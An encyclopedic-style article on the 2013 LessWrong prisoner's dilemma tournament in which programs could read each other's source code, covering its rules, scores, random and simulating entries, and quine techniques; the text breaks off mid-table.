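# The 2013 LessWrong prisoner's dilemma tournament with visible source code

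## The game, the rules and the scores

In the summer of 2013 Alex Mennen ran a programming contest on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and decision theory. The entries were short programs that played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it ("defect"). Every program received its opponent's full source code before it chose. Each of the 21 programs played every other once, and the highest total score won. Theorists had known since the 1980s that programs able to read each other's code could have good reason to cooperate even in a single game, but as far as Mennen knew, nobody had held a tournament to find out what people would submit. Margaret Sy won with a program that ignored its opponent's code and picked its move at random, with a bias towards defecting.

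### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

The game takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by informing on the other. Each player picks Cooperate (C) or Defect (D) without first seeing the other's pick. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, mutual cooperation gives each player R, and mutual defection gives each P. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In Mennen's tournament, T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

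Defecting earns a player 3 points instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the opponent does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. If the same players meet many times, fear of retaliation can keep them cooperating. Mennen ran a one-shot game, which has no later round in which to retaliate.

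Some writers have still argued for cooperating. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces one such argument to Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a later version by Howard. According to this argument, two fully rational players in the same position will make the same choice, just as two good students working the same sum will get the same answer. They will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and mutual cooperation is better. Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". Its weak point is the premise that the players are similar enough, which each has to take on trust. It is also far from obvious that one person's choice to cooperate influences the choice of someone in another room.

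With visible source code, a player can inspect the opponent's program instead of relying on that trust. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) define the new game compactly. The expression run(π‖π′) denotes the move that program π returns when it receives the code of program π′. If the two players submit π₁ and π₂, their moves are run(π₁‖π₂) and run(π₂‖π₁), and they collect the ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs for those moves. Choosing a program is therefore itself a game, with programs in place of moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player can gain by submitting a different one. In symbols, U₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ U₁(π′, π₂) for every alternative π′ the first player could submit, where U₁ is that player's payoff, and the same holds for the second player.

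The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since no program can score more than 1 point against DefectBot. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but there are now cooperative equilibria too. A program can make its cooperation depend on whether the opponent's code has some property, so an opponent that drops the property in order to defect loses that cooperation. The oldest example is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

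This theory covers pairs of programs, but each tournament entry had to play against twenty others by twenty other people, most of them unknown to its author. A clever condition for cooperating gains a program nothing if no opponent satisfies it or checks for it. Knowing which pairs are in equilibrium was therefore only modest help in deciding what to submit.

### Where the contest came from

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists three early descriptions of a program that cooperates with its copies, by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998. Also in the 1980s, Binmore imagined players as Turing machines (idealised computers) that swap their code numbers before play, though he still considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational, as Barasz and colleagues note. Tennenholtz's 2004 work gave program equilibrium its name, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's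 Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) credits him as the first to study the game in which players read each other's code, although the earlier descriptions predate his work.

LessWrong users had discussed the subject well before 2013. One version discussed in the thread *Reformalizing PD* let programs simulate their opponents but not read them. In 2011 a user called prase announced a contest in the iterated game in *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*. Each match lasted 100 turns. On each turn, both players got 4 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected, while a lone defector got 7 and its opponent 0. Entrants could not see each other's code and had to judge an opponent by its past moves. After the results Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the forum, proposed several variants, one of which gave each program a copy of its opponent's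 source, a limit of 10,000 instructions and a built-in function for simulating code. Another user, darius, soon wrote a small working version of it in the programming language Scheme. The organiser of a follow-up, *New prisoner's dilemma and chicken tournament*, planned two contests but received fewer than eight entries for each and ran neither. Mennen announced the visible-source tournament in June 2013, and one reader emailed invitations to Tennenholtz and to Michael Wooldridge, another researcher in the field.

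### The rules

Each entrant sent Mennen one function in Scheme, a dialect of the language Lisp. The function took the opponent's source code as its only input and had to return the symbol C or D. Mennen ran the entries in Racket, a programming system descended from Scheme. Each of the 21 entries played one round against every other entry, for a total of 210 games, 20 per program. Entries were due at noon Pacific time on 5 July. A user named VincentYu put up a prize of half a bitcoin, then worth about 50 dollars.

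Several readers did not enter because they did not know Lisp and did not want to learn it for the tournament, and some thought Java or Python would have drawn more entrants. The argument for Scheme was that its programs are much easier for other programs to analyze than Python or Java programs are. A Scheme program is a list of symbols and smaller lists, the kind of data Scheme handles best, so an entry can examine its opponent's code with ordinary list operations.

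A program had 10 seconds to answer. It could use random numbers, read the clock and start parallel threads, but it could not load extra libraries. Mennen at first banned only opening files, but extended the ban to all input and output after a participant pointed out that a program might fetch code over a network. Nobody could contribute to more than one entry or copy another entrant's code. Without these limits, one person could have filled the field with programs that favoured one another. Entrants could still describe their programs to each other, and did so at length. Mennen offered to let an entrant with two ideas have the second program play everybody, without counting its games.

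Mennen first tried to enforce the time limit with a timer that would stop a program from a parallel thread, but a program in an endless loop ran for about 18 seconds before the timer stopped it. One participant warned that the problem would get worse in the real contest, because many entries would start their own timers, which would compete with the organiser's. Mennen decided instead to watch the clock, stop slow programs by hand and discard any answer that took more than 10 seconds.

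### Eval, simulation and quines

The announcement included a short example of a valid entry:

```
(lambda (x)
    (if (eq? ((eval x) '(lambda (y) 'C)) 'C)
        'C
        'D))
```

The word lambda introduces a function, whose input x is the opponent's code. That code is only a list of symbols until the Scheme command eval turns it into a working function. An apostrophe marks what follows as plain text that Scheme should not run. The second line builds a working copy of the opponent, runs it on the text of a CooperateBot, `(lambda (y) 'C)`, and checks whether the result is C. The example program cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with that CooperateBot, and defects otherwise. Participants called a program with this rule JusticeBot.

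The main tool of the contest was simulation, which means running an opponent's code on some input to see what it returns. It is attractive because it works without any analysis of how the opponent's code works. Against a DefectBot, the simulation returns D, so the example program defects. Against a copy of itself, the simulated copy runs its own test on the CooperateBot, gets C, and returns C, so both copies cooperate.

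The example also has two weaknesses. It learns how the opponent treats a CooperateBot, but the opponent may treat the example differently. The simulation also counts toward the example's own 10-second limit, so an opponent that loops forever or runs too slowly will make the example run out of time unless the author adds a timer that abandons the simulation.

The obvious way for a program to fix the first weakness is to simulate the opponent playing against itself, but there are two obstacles. Barasz and colleagues point out that if both programs do this, they enter an infinite regress, with the first simulating the second, which simulates the first, and so on until time runs out. More basically, a program needs its own code to show to the simulated opponent, and Mennen's rules supplied only the opponent's code.

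A quine gets round this. It is a program that can reproduce its own source code without reading it from a file. That sounds circular, since a program that simply contained a copy of its own text would be longer than the text it contained. The trick is to store only part of the program as a quoted template and to use the template twice, once as instructions and once as data. A standard Scheme example is a single line:

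```
((lambda (x) (list x (list 'quote x)))
 '(lambda (x) (list x (list 'quote x))))
```

The first half of the self-reproducing program is a function that takes a piece of text and returns it followed by a quoted copy. The second half is the first half's text in quotation marks. Given its own text, the function returns that text followed by the quoted copy, which together make up the whole program. A larger program, such as a contest entry, could use the same method to reproduce its own source code and pass it to the simulated opponent. It could also alter the copy first, for instance by lowering a counter, which is how several entrants escaped the infinite regress.

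A participant asked why each program was not also given its own source as a second input, and Mennen was at first willing to allow it. The choice hardly matters in theoretical work. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes that programs have direct access to their own code and remarks that quines would give all the same results. Another participant in the LessWrong thread found a case where it might matter. A program could test its opponent by making two disguised versions of it, each with the text scrambled differently and a routine added to unscramble and run it. Both versions behave exactly like the original, so if they fail to cooperate with each other, the original probably decides when to cooperate by comparing text, which is a reason to distrust it. But a program that received its true source as an input could detect the disguise and adjust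 its answer, which would spoil the test. Somebody replied that a wrapper could hide the disguise again by feeding the program its original source. Mennen was not persuaded that the change was harmless and left the rule alone.

### Payoffs, crashes and timeouts

If a program crashed, ran out of time or returned something unusable, Mennen classed the result as "Other". Even returning the full word "Cooperate" instead of the symbol C counted as "Other". A program that produced "Other" earned what it would have earned by cooperating, while its opponent earned what the opponent would have earned against a defector. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row program's score and the second is the column program's.

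| | C | D | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Other** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Mennen wanted nobody to have a reason to fail on purpose or to make an opponent fail. The scoring fully achieves the first aim, because in every column the "Other" row gives one point less than the D row. A program designed not to cooperate should therefore always output D in time. This is stricter than the convention in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, where a program that never halts counts as having made some default move, such as D. If the default were D, an endless loop would earn 3 points against a cooperator, the same as defecting. A participant in the thread urged Mennen to adopt such a rule, arguing that the extra category had turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game with three moves.

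The second aim holds only for entrants who care only about their own points. A defector gets 1 point whether its opponent defects or times out, so it gains nothing directly by making the opponent time out. But the opponent then gets 0 instead of 1, and the prize went to the highest total. One participant made this objection before the contest. Mennen answered that taking one point from one rival would matter little in a large field, and that a program that examined its opponent closely enough to fall into such a trap was probably looking for a way to cooperate. The objector was not satisfied, because the lost points could add up if every sophisticated entrant set the trap whenever mutual defection looked unavoidable. The objector's arithmetic was correct, and in the discussion under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the entrant Quinn gave the same reason for a program that stalled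 for nine seconds before it defected.

### How to read a score

These payoffs have a convenient property. Changing the opponent's move from D to C is worth 2 points to a program whatever the program itself plays, since its payoff rises from 0 to 2 if it cooperates and from 1 to 3 if it defects. Changing its own move from C to D is worth 1 point whatever the opponent plays. The two effects never interact, and a program that cooperates with a defector starts from 0. Over all 20 games, then,

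**score = 2 × cooperations received + own defections.**

"Cooperations received" means the number of opponents that returned C against the entry. The score needs no separate term for failures, because a program that crashes has not defected and so gets no point for its own move, and its opponent receives no cooperation.

In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting can depend on the opponent's move. In prase's contest, a defector gained 3 extra points against a cooperator (7 instead of 4) but only 1 against another defector. Mennen's version has the same structure as the game in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, where a player who defects always destroys 2 units of the opponent's payoff to gain 1.

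Under the formula, defecting always adds 1 point to a program's score, and an opponent's cooperation adds 2. Being the sort of program that cooperates therefore gives a higher expected score against a given opponent only if it raises the chance of that opponent's cooperation by more than one half. A participant called Sniffnoy planned an entry based on this threshold. It would estimate the probability that its own choice could affect the opponent's and cooperate if the estimate was at least one half. Sniffnoy later decided that the plan did not make sense in general, and no entry under that name reached the tournament.

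Each of the 21 programs would have scored 40 if all had cooperated in every game, and 20 if all had defected. A program that always defected would score at least 20, and the highest possible score was 60, for defecting against 20 cooperators. Sy's winning total was 39, one point less than every program would have scored if all had cooperated. The lowest total was 20.

Individual scores can be split in the same way, into points for a program's own defections and points for its opponents' cooperation. Participants who went through the chart of games found that selbram's program never cooperated, so it got 20 of its 34 points from its own defections and the other 14 from seven opponents that cooperated with it. Sy's program cooperated once, and got 19 of its 39 points from defecting and 20 from ten opponents that cooperated with it. The three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 28 and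 26, so 12, 14 and 13 opponents cooperated with them.

The 21 totals add up to 617 points, an average of about 29.4, which is slightly below the midpoint between universal defection and universal cooperation. By the formula, 197 or slightly more of the programs' 420 choices were cooperative, depending on how many programs failed to answer. The field therefore cooperated a little less than half the time.

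Mennen published the source code and the totals, and many entrants explained their programs in the discussion afterwards. The descriptions of individual entries are based on those explanations and on other participants' readings of the code. The letters in the table are Mennen's labels for the entries, and the labels C and D do not refer to the moves. Some entrants gave their own name, some the name of their program and some both. The official score is the total from the single run that decided the tournament. A participant later ran the whole contest another 100 times. The rerun mean is each entry's average total over those runs, and ranking the entries by it gives a different order from the official scores.

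| Letter | Entry | Official score | Rerun mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 |
| A | rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 |
| C | THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 |
| G | itaibn | 34 | 28.42 |
| K | selbram | 34 | 36.15 |
| N | BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 |
| R | So8res, NateBot | 33 | 32.93 |
| S | Quinn | 33 | 37.08 |
| O | caa | 32 | 31.06 |
| E | Devin Bayer | 30 | 28.75 |
| I | Sean Nolan | 28 | 26.06 |
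| B | Watson Ladd | 27 | 28.53 |
| F | Billy, Mimic-- | 27 | 29.62 |
| J | oaz | 26 | 26.10 |
| L | Alexei | 25 | 27.21 |
| M | LEmma | 25 | 25.14 |
| P | nshepperd | 25 | 26.55 |
| D | skepsci | 24 | 24.94 |
| H | CooperateBot | 24 | 26.12 |
| T | HonoreDB | 23 | 26.43 |
| U | SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | 20 | 24.24 |

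## Programs that ignored the opponent: the random winners and the unconditional cooperators

At least six of the 21 entries ignored the opponent's code, and three of them took the top three places. Margaret Sy's program (Q in Mennen's lettering) defected with 80% probability and otherwise cooperated. The programs from rpglover64 (A) and an entrant known only as THE BLACK KNIGHT (C) cooperated or defected with equal probability. These three programs scored 39, 38 and 36. The other three (H, I and J) always cooperated, and none finished higher than eleventh. itaibn's program (G) probably ignored the opponent's code too, but the evidence is mixed.

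### How a coin gets past a simulation

One simulation on the right input is enough to predict a deterministic program's move, because the program always gives the same output for the same input. A random program makes a new draw on each run, so if Sy's program cooperates in a simulation, it still has an 80% chance of defecting in the real game.

selbram, who wrote the always-defecting entry K, explained the random programs' success this way in the discussion under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. In simulation, a random program will sometimes happen to produce exactly the moves that make it look worth cooperating with, and then defect when the game is played for points.

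How much this helps depends on the test. A JusticeBot runs its opponent once against a CooperateBot, so if a random program defects with probability d, the JusticeBot cooperates with it with probability 1 − d. By the scoring formula, the random program's expected score is d + 2(1 − d) = 2 − d points, which is 1.5 for a fair coin flip and 1.2 for Sy's program. Both do better than a DefectBot, which gets 1, but worse than a CooperateBot, which gets 2.

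Against a stricter test, random play scores better than always cooperating or always defecting. HonoreDB's entry (T) ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot and defected if the opponent cooperated both times. Otherwise, it simulated the opponent again and copied the move. A CooperateBot cooperates in both runs, so T defects and the CooperateBot gets 0 points. A DefectBot passes the first part, but T then copies its defection, so the DefectBot gets 1. A program that chooses each move with equal probability passes the first part three times in four and then cooperates in the next simulation half the time, so T cooperates with it with probability 3/8. Its expected score is 0.5 + 2 × 3/8 = 1.25.

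| Program | Expected points against a JusticeBot | Expected points against HonoreDB's T |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 |
| Fair coin (A, C) | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Sy's program (Q) | 1.2 | 1.18 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |

To get cooperation from T, a program has to defect in the first part of the test and cooperate in the second. A program that always makes the same move cannot do both, but a random program sometimes does. This advantage is only a fraction of a point per game, though, and selbram also gave some of the credit to luck.

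The trick works only if nobody can predict the random draws. A computer calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and anyone who knows the seed can calculate them too. Before the contest, one participant asked what seed Mennen would use and suggested one that nobody could guess in advance, such as a number derived from the first Bitcoin block created after the deadline.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a later theoretical paper by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that simulate one another, with and without shared randomness. With shared randomness, all the programs can read the same stream of random numbers, so a simulator can replay its opponent with the numbers the opponent will actually use. Tennenholtz had proved, roughly, that programs that read each other's code can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what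 that player could secure alone, a result known as a "folk theorem". The later paper shows that programs relying on simulation cannot sustain all of these outcomes without shared randomness. This result is about equilibria, so it does not imply that random programs should win tournaments, but the random entries in Mennen's contest did exploit the same difference between a simulated draw and the real one.

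### What it would have cost to catch them

After the results, several people wrote that they would have tested for randomness if they had expected so much of it. The person behind THE BLACK KNIGHT suggested two tests. A program could search its opponent's code for the word "random", or it could simulate the opponent ten times, go with any clear majority, and treat a nearly even split as a sign of randomness.

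Ten simulations would have been very effective against Sy's program, which had an 88% chance of defecting at least seven times and less than one chance in a thousand of cooperating that often. A fair coin is harder to detect. It gives four to six Cs about 66% of the time, but 17% of the time it gives at least seven and passes for a cooperator. That is still a big improvement on a single simulation, which a coin passes half the time. Against a JusticeBot that ran it ten times, a coin would average only about 0.84 points, less than a DefectBot.

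Running an opponent repeatedly uses up the tester's own 10 seconds. Quinn's entry waited nine seconds before it defected, so ten full runs would have taken a minute and a half. A tester would therefore have needed a timer as well as a loop. One participant didn't bother to write even the loop, because loops are awkward in Lisp.

Searching the source code for the word "random" is a much quicker way to detect coin-flipping programs, but other programs also used random numbers. A MimicBot simulates its opponent playing against a copy of the MimicBot, then copies the opponent's move. Some designs cooperated outright in a small share of runs so that two MimicBots would not simulate each other forever. selbram's program was a MimicBot with an extra check, and according to Sniffnoy's notes on the code, it called the random function only to produce a one-in-a-hundred chance. A tester that defected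 whenever it found the word "random" would have missed chances to cooperate with such programs. A coin-flipping program could also have avoided the word by checking whether the clock's current millisecond was odd or even, which is about as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Repeated simulation has trouble with MimicBots too. A reader called fractalman had planned an entry but did not have time to learn Scheme. It would have run each opponent five times against various DefectBots and defected if the opponent cooperated even once. fractalman wanted to exempt MimicBots, which had a small chance of cooperating, but was not sure how to recognise them.

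Detecting random programs would have gained little. Defecting against one instead of cooperating gains 1 point, so perfect detection was worth at most 4 points in a field with four random programs. Detection would have hurt the random programs far more. If all 20 opponents had defected against it, Sy's program would have averaged 16 points, and a coin would have averaged 10. One commenter predicted that random programs would be "utterly destroyed" in a second tournament, which would have been true if the other programs had checked for them.

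### How Sy's program reached 39

Defections earned 19 of Sy's 39 points, an unusually high number for her program. A commenter who went through the chart of games found that the program cooperated only with selbram's K.

At 80% per game, a program should defect 16 times in 20 games on average. The chance of 19 or more defections is

20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ + 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.058 + 0.012 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. In the 100 reruns the program averaged 34.95 points, so its official score was about 4 points above its usual level. The three extra defections account for 3 of those points. The other point came from the opponents' moves. An average of 34.95 with 16 defections implies about 9.5 cooperations received, and in the official run there were ten.

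With 16 defections and the same ten opponents cooperating, Sy's program would have scored 3 points fewer, or 36, which would have put it level with THE BLACK KNIGHT and behind rpglover64. The three additional opponents it would then have cooperated with would also have gained 2 points each. Luck was not the only reason the program did well, since only Quinn's and selbram's had higher averages in the reruns.

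The two coin-flipping programs owed more to luck. rpglover64's scored 38 in the official run but averaged 32.03 in reruns, and THE BLACK KNIGHT's scored 36 but averaged 32.48. Those averages ranked them seventh and sixth, respectively. The programs behaved identically, so the 2-point difference in their official scores was due to chance.

Random programs were well suited to a contest decided by a single run. If a program defects on a fair coin toss, its number of defections in 20 games has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the tosses alone typically move its total by about 2 points up or down, before any luck in the opponents' moves. Since only the highest total won the prize, a middling program with a wide spread of scores had a better chance of winning than an equally good but steadier one. A participant called solipsist gave this as a reason to run more trials next time. BloodyShrimp,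 who wrote entry N, thought the spread was probably a large part of why people had submitted random programs. That may be true of some of them, but the person behind THE BLACK KNIGHT seemed surprised and asked how so many programs could have done worse than random.

### The case of itaibn's program

itaibn's G scored 34 and shared fourth place with selbram and BloodyShrimp. BloodyShrimp described it as another random program that its author had "obfuscated somewhat", which would make almost a fifth of the field random. Sniffnoy noticed that the code contained a condition that could only ever come out one way, but could not see what it was for. A decoy would explain it.

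If G was random, however, it was probably not a fair coin. It averaged 28.42 in the reruns, nearly 4 points below the two coin-flipping programs. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that size over 100 runs, because similar programs had much closer averages. The three identical CooperateBots were within 0.06 of one another, and the two coin-flippers, whose own tosses add more noise, were less than half a point apart.

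The simplest explanation is that G was biased towards cooperating. Its average is a little over a third of the way from the CooperateBots' average to the coins', about where a program that defected in a fifth of its games would be. In the official run it also cooperated with all three CooperateBots, which a fair coin would do only one time in eight. G may instead have been a fair coin whose disguised code put off opponents that searched for particular words. Participants' descriptions of the code do not show which explanation is right.

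### Why three people entered a CooperateBot

Entry H was called CooperateBot, and Sean Nolan and oaz submitted I and J. All three programs returned C and did nothing else. One reader thought they simulated something first and then cooperated regardless, and guessed that this had made them look too complicated to exploit. BloodyShrimp replied that the supposed simulation was only the function's list of inputs.

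The differences between the three scores (24, 28 and 26) come down to one or two opponents whose random draws happened to go differently.

One of the three authors had read the announcement thread to see what other people were planning. The discussion focused much more on securing mutual cooperation than on exploiting weak programs, so the author guessed that the sophisticated entries would cooperate with a CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with one another. Another participant pointed out that this reasoning was flawed because people designing exploitative programs had little reason to discuss them in public.

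Illano, who had also submitted a CooperateBot, had run a trial contest in Python with many of the strategies described in the thread, leaving out those that relied on some unspecified way of predicting the opponent perfectly. Many of the proposed programs checked whether their opponent would cooperate with a CooperateBot, and an actual CooperateBot ranked fairly high. It did badly mainly against random programs and DefectBots. Illano also expected the cleverer programs to cooperate with it, because defecting would ruin their chances of tricking the simpler programs that used a CooperateBot as a test.

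Illano had two other reasons. A CooperateBot would provide a baseline for judging how well the other programs did, and Illano did not really know Scheme and could not translate the more complex Python programs in the time available.

The authors guessed partly right about how other programs would treat a CooperateBot. In the reruns, the three CooperateBots averaged about 26.1 points, which means that about 13 of their 20 opponents cooperated. But that score was more than 3 points below the field's average. The Python trial could include only strategies that people had described, and the real field contained at least three random programs as well as K, which always defected. A CooperateBot also could not score more than 40, so it would have needed all 20 opponents to cooperate to beat Sy's 39.

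### The argument about trying to win

The three CooperateBots irritated Quinn, who at first called their authors "trolls" and later explained that people who submit a CooperateBot are probably not trying to win. Quinn had written a program that cooperated with CooperateBots, in the hope of tricking entries such as Watson Ladd's (B), so it gave up a point against each of the three.

Another participant, wedrifid, replied that anyone who chose to cooperate with CooperateBots to trick others, and guessed wrong about the field, had only themselves to blame. Others questioned whether an entry could be judged by its simplicity. Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's previous move in the repeated game, is also very simple, and it might have looked like a joke too before anyone had seen how well it does. One commenter thought that learning how strategies fare against each other was more interesting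 than winning, and that if random programs had distorted the results, the rules were at fault.

Qiaochu Yuan argued that people do many things in games besides trying to win, especially when the prize is small, and that a good player takes this into account when predicting what the others will do. Yuan's example was a game in which everyone picks a number and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players are rational and expect the same of each other, they should all pick zero. Yuan always picks the highest number allowed, which has almost no chance of winning but raises the average, so anyone who picked zero on the assumption that everybody was playing to win is likely to lose.

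Quinn accepted this, said the wrong guess was Quinn's own mistake, and changed "trolls" to "players". Yuan's criticism also applies to entrants who cooperated with CooperateBots because they thought nobody would submit one. The commenter Zvi found such cooperation "utterly insane in context", and would have predicted fewer than three CooperateBots but a good chance of at least one. Theorists still discuss how to avoid cooperating with CooperateBot, for example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with one of the researchers behind the work on simulating programs.

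Quinn and Yuan agreed with a participant called evec that the organiser should have entered some simple programs and announced them in advance. evec wanted one CooperateBot and one DefectBot. The tournament had three CooperateBots and no plain DefectBot.

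## Programs that simulated the opponent and copied its move

A MimicBot simulated its opponent and copied the resulting move. It was meant to treat each opponent as the opponent treated it. If the copying were perfect, the two moves would always match, so an opponent would get 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and could never get the 3 points for defecting against a cooperator. Any opponent able to deduce this should cooperate.

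### Why two MimicBots never finish

Two MimicBots that simulate each other enter an infinite regress and run out of time, so each gets 0 points, one fewer than if both had defected.

Some obvious repairs don't work. A participant called Lumifer suggested simulating the opponent repeatedly for 9.5 seconds and playing its more frequent move, but soon withdrew the idea. The program would have checked the time only between simulations, and the first simulation would never have ended against a program like itself.

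In another LessWrong discussion, about a similar program by the user DuncanS, one commenter proposed comparing the two source codes first and cooperating if they were identical. This would stop exact copies from looping, but two MimicBots written by different people will differ at least in trivial ways and would still loop. Another commenter suggested that the program drop the simulation after 9,500 of 10,000 permitted steps and fall back on something simple, but noted that opponents would then have a reason to use up nearly all the time to trigger the fallback.

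The rules of the variant that Yudkowsky proposed in 2011 gave programs a way to avoid simulating each other endlessly. When a simulated program tried to run its own simulation, the outer program could either let that simulation run or supply an answer. A program could therefore find out what its opponent would do after simulating it and seeing it cooperate. Mennen's contest provided only Scheme's ordinary eval, so entrants had to write their own code to stop the nested simulations. They discussed two main ways to do this, one using a random number and the other a counter.

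### A random exit

The user solipsist posted the random version. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent on the MimicBot's own source and returns the result. With ε set to one in a hundred, the core of the program in Scheme would be:

```
(if (= (random 100) 0)
    'C
    ((eval opponent) my-source))
```

Here `my-source` stands for the program's own text, which it produces with a quine.

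When two MimicBots meet, they still start simulating each other, but each new copy has probability ε of answering C and ending the chain. Every copy above it then returns C too, up to the real game, so two MimicBots always cooperate if they finish in time. One reader thought solipsist must have meant that the program defected with probability ε, but then every chain would have ended in D and two MimicBots would always have defected against each other.

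The chain of simulations has probability ε of ending at each program, so its average length is 1/ε programs. With ε at 0.01, the average is 100, and about one chain in 150 is longer than 500.

The unconditional cooperation makes the copying slightly imperfect, and an opponent might try to profit from that. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability c. The MimicBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. By the scoring formula, the opponent's expected payoff is

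2(ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

The opponent's expected score rises with c exactly when ε is below 1/2. An opponent that always cooperates gets 2 points, and one that always defects gets 1 + 2ε, which is 1.02 when ε is 0.01. The two scores are equal at ε = 1/2, and above that defecting scores higher. So solipsist could choose any value below 1/2, and a value just under it would make the average chain only slightly longer than two programs.

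The calculation assumes that the opponent cooperates as often in the simulation as in the real game. That is a fair assumption in solipsist's design, because the simulated opponent receives the same text as the real one. An opponent would need some other clue, such as the clock, to tell the simulation from the real game.

A larger ε shortens the chain but loses more points against DefectBots. A MimicBot averages 1 − ε points against a DefectBot instead of 1, so against 20 of them it would lose 0.2 points in total with an ε of 0.01 and 8 points with an ε of 0.4.

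Nate Soares, posting as So8res, expected other entries to exploit the program both when it cooperated at once and when it acted on a simulation of the opponent against a MimicBot that had cooperated at once. He "strongly" recommended running two rounds of simulation before allowing the random exit.

solipsist preferred to deal with such cases separately. The program would first run a list of tests, defect against anything that acted like a CooperateBot or another easy target, and mimic everyone else. So8res replied that this could work if the program showed its opponents a plain MimicBot instead of an exact copy of itself. Otherwise, when one of two such programs cooperated through its random exit, the other would take it for a CooperateBot and defect.

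The MimicBot's source did not contain the symbol D, and solipsist thought this might help other programs prove that it would not defect against them. But the proof would not be trivial, because a program without a D in its source can still defect. It could take the symbol from its opponent's code, or run the opponent against a few simple programs until the opponent returned something other than C, and then play that.

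solipsist asked whether there was any literature on such a program. One reader replied that, as far as they knew, work on program equilibrium had not dealt with random strategies. Caspar Oesterheld published the same algorithm in 2019, with proofs, under the name ϵGroundedFairBot.

### A counter instead of a coin

Late in the entry period, So8res posted an appeal to "procrastinators" who had not yet submitted a program, and proposed a MimicBot defined by rank. CooperateBot has rank 0. A MimicBot of rank N simulates its opponent against a bot of rank N − 1 and copies the opponent's move. A rank 1 MimicBot therefore simulates its opponent against CooperateBot, which makes it a JusticeBot.

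The chain of simulations has to end because the rank falls with each new copy. When a rank 2 MimicBot plays a rank 3, for example, the rank 2 program runs the rank 3 program on a rank 1. That copy of the rank 3 program runs the rank 1 program on a rank 2, which runs the rank 2 program on a rank 0, which runs the rank 0 program. The rank 0 program returns C, and all the programs above it copy that move. The same thing happens with any pair of ranks, and the number of nested simulations is at most about twice the lower rank. Ranked MimicBots also cooperate with solipsist's kind.

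So8res distinguished this from cooperating whenever a simulation takes too long, which would be "suicide" because a slow defector would collect 3 points. With the counter, only the last copy in the chain cooperates unconditionally. If an opponent defects against the hundredth copy because that copy always cooperates, the ninety-ninth copy defects in response. So does each copy above it, and the real game ends in mutual defection.

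### How the program makes a weaker copy of itself

To play this way, a program has to produce its own source code with one number changed. So8res called this a "degrading quine" and posted instructions. The program has this general shape:

```
(lambda (them)
  (letrec ([counter  10]
           [template '( ... )]
           [quine    (lambda (code) ... )])
    (if (or (= counter 0)
            (eq? ((eval them) (quine template)) 'C))
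        'C
        'D)))
```

The command letrec names the counter, a template and a function that fills in the template. The template is the text of the whole program with gaps, which So8res marked with odd negative numbers. The number −1 marks where the counter goes, and −3 marks where the template itself goes.

With the counter at 10, the program works as follows:

1. The function goes through the template piece by piece and copies ordinary code unchanged.
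2. Where it finds −1, it writes the current counter minus one, which is 9.
3. Where it finds −3, it writes a quoted copy of the template, with the gaps still in it.
4. The result is a complete program of rank 9. The rank 10 program runs the opponent on it and copies the move.
5. If the simulated opponent runs the rank 9 program, that program builds one of rank 8 in the same way. A program whose counter is 0 returns C without simulating anything.

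The third step is the ordinary quine trick. Because the template keeps its gaps, each copy can make a further copy.

The function has to recognise −1, but the template contains a copy of the function. If the function's code included −1, the function would find that number in the template and overwrite it. So8res therefore had the function add 1 to each negative number and check whether the result was 0. To recognise −3, it added 1 and checked for −2. The gaps are all odd numbers, so the function does not overwrite the −2 in the copy of its code.

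The author had to paste the code into the template by hand and repeat every later change there. So8res also suggested a version that passed down its starting time instead of a counter and used a CooperateBot once enough time had gone by.

### What it takes to exploit a rank

A ranked MimicBot simulates the opponent against the bot one rank below, not against an exact copy of itself as solipsist's program does. An opponent that treats the two ranks differently can therefore exploit it. A JusticeBot, for instance, loses to a program that cooperates only with CooperateBots.

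To exploit a rank 10 MimicBot, a program has to cooperate with rank 9 and defect against rank 10. Suppose its author guesses that most MimicBots will have rank 10 and writes a program that cooperates with every rank up to 9 and defects against 10 and above. The result depends on the rank it actually meets:

| Opponent's actual rank | Rank shown in the simulation | MimicBot's move | Exploiter's move | Points for exploiter, MimicBot |
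|---|---|---|---|---|
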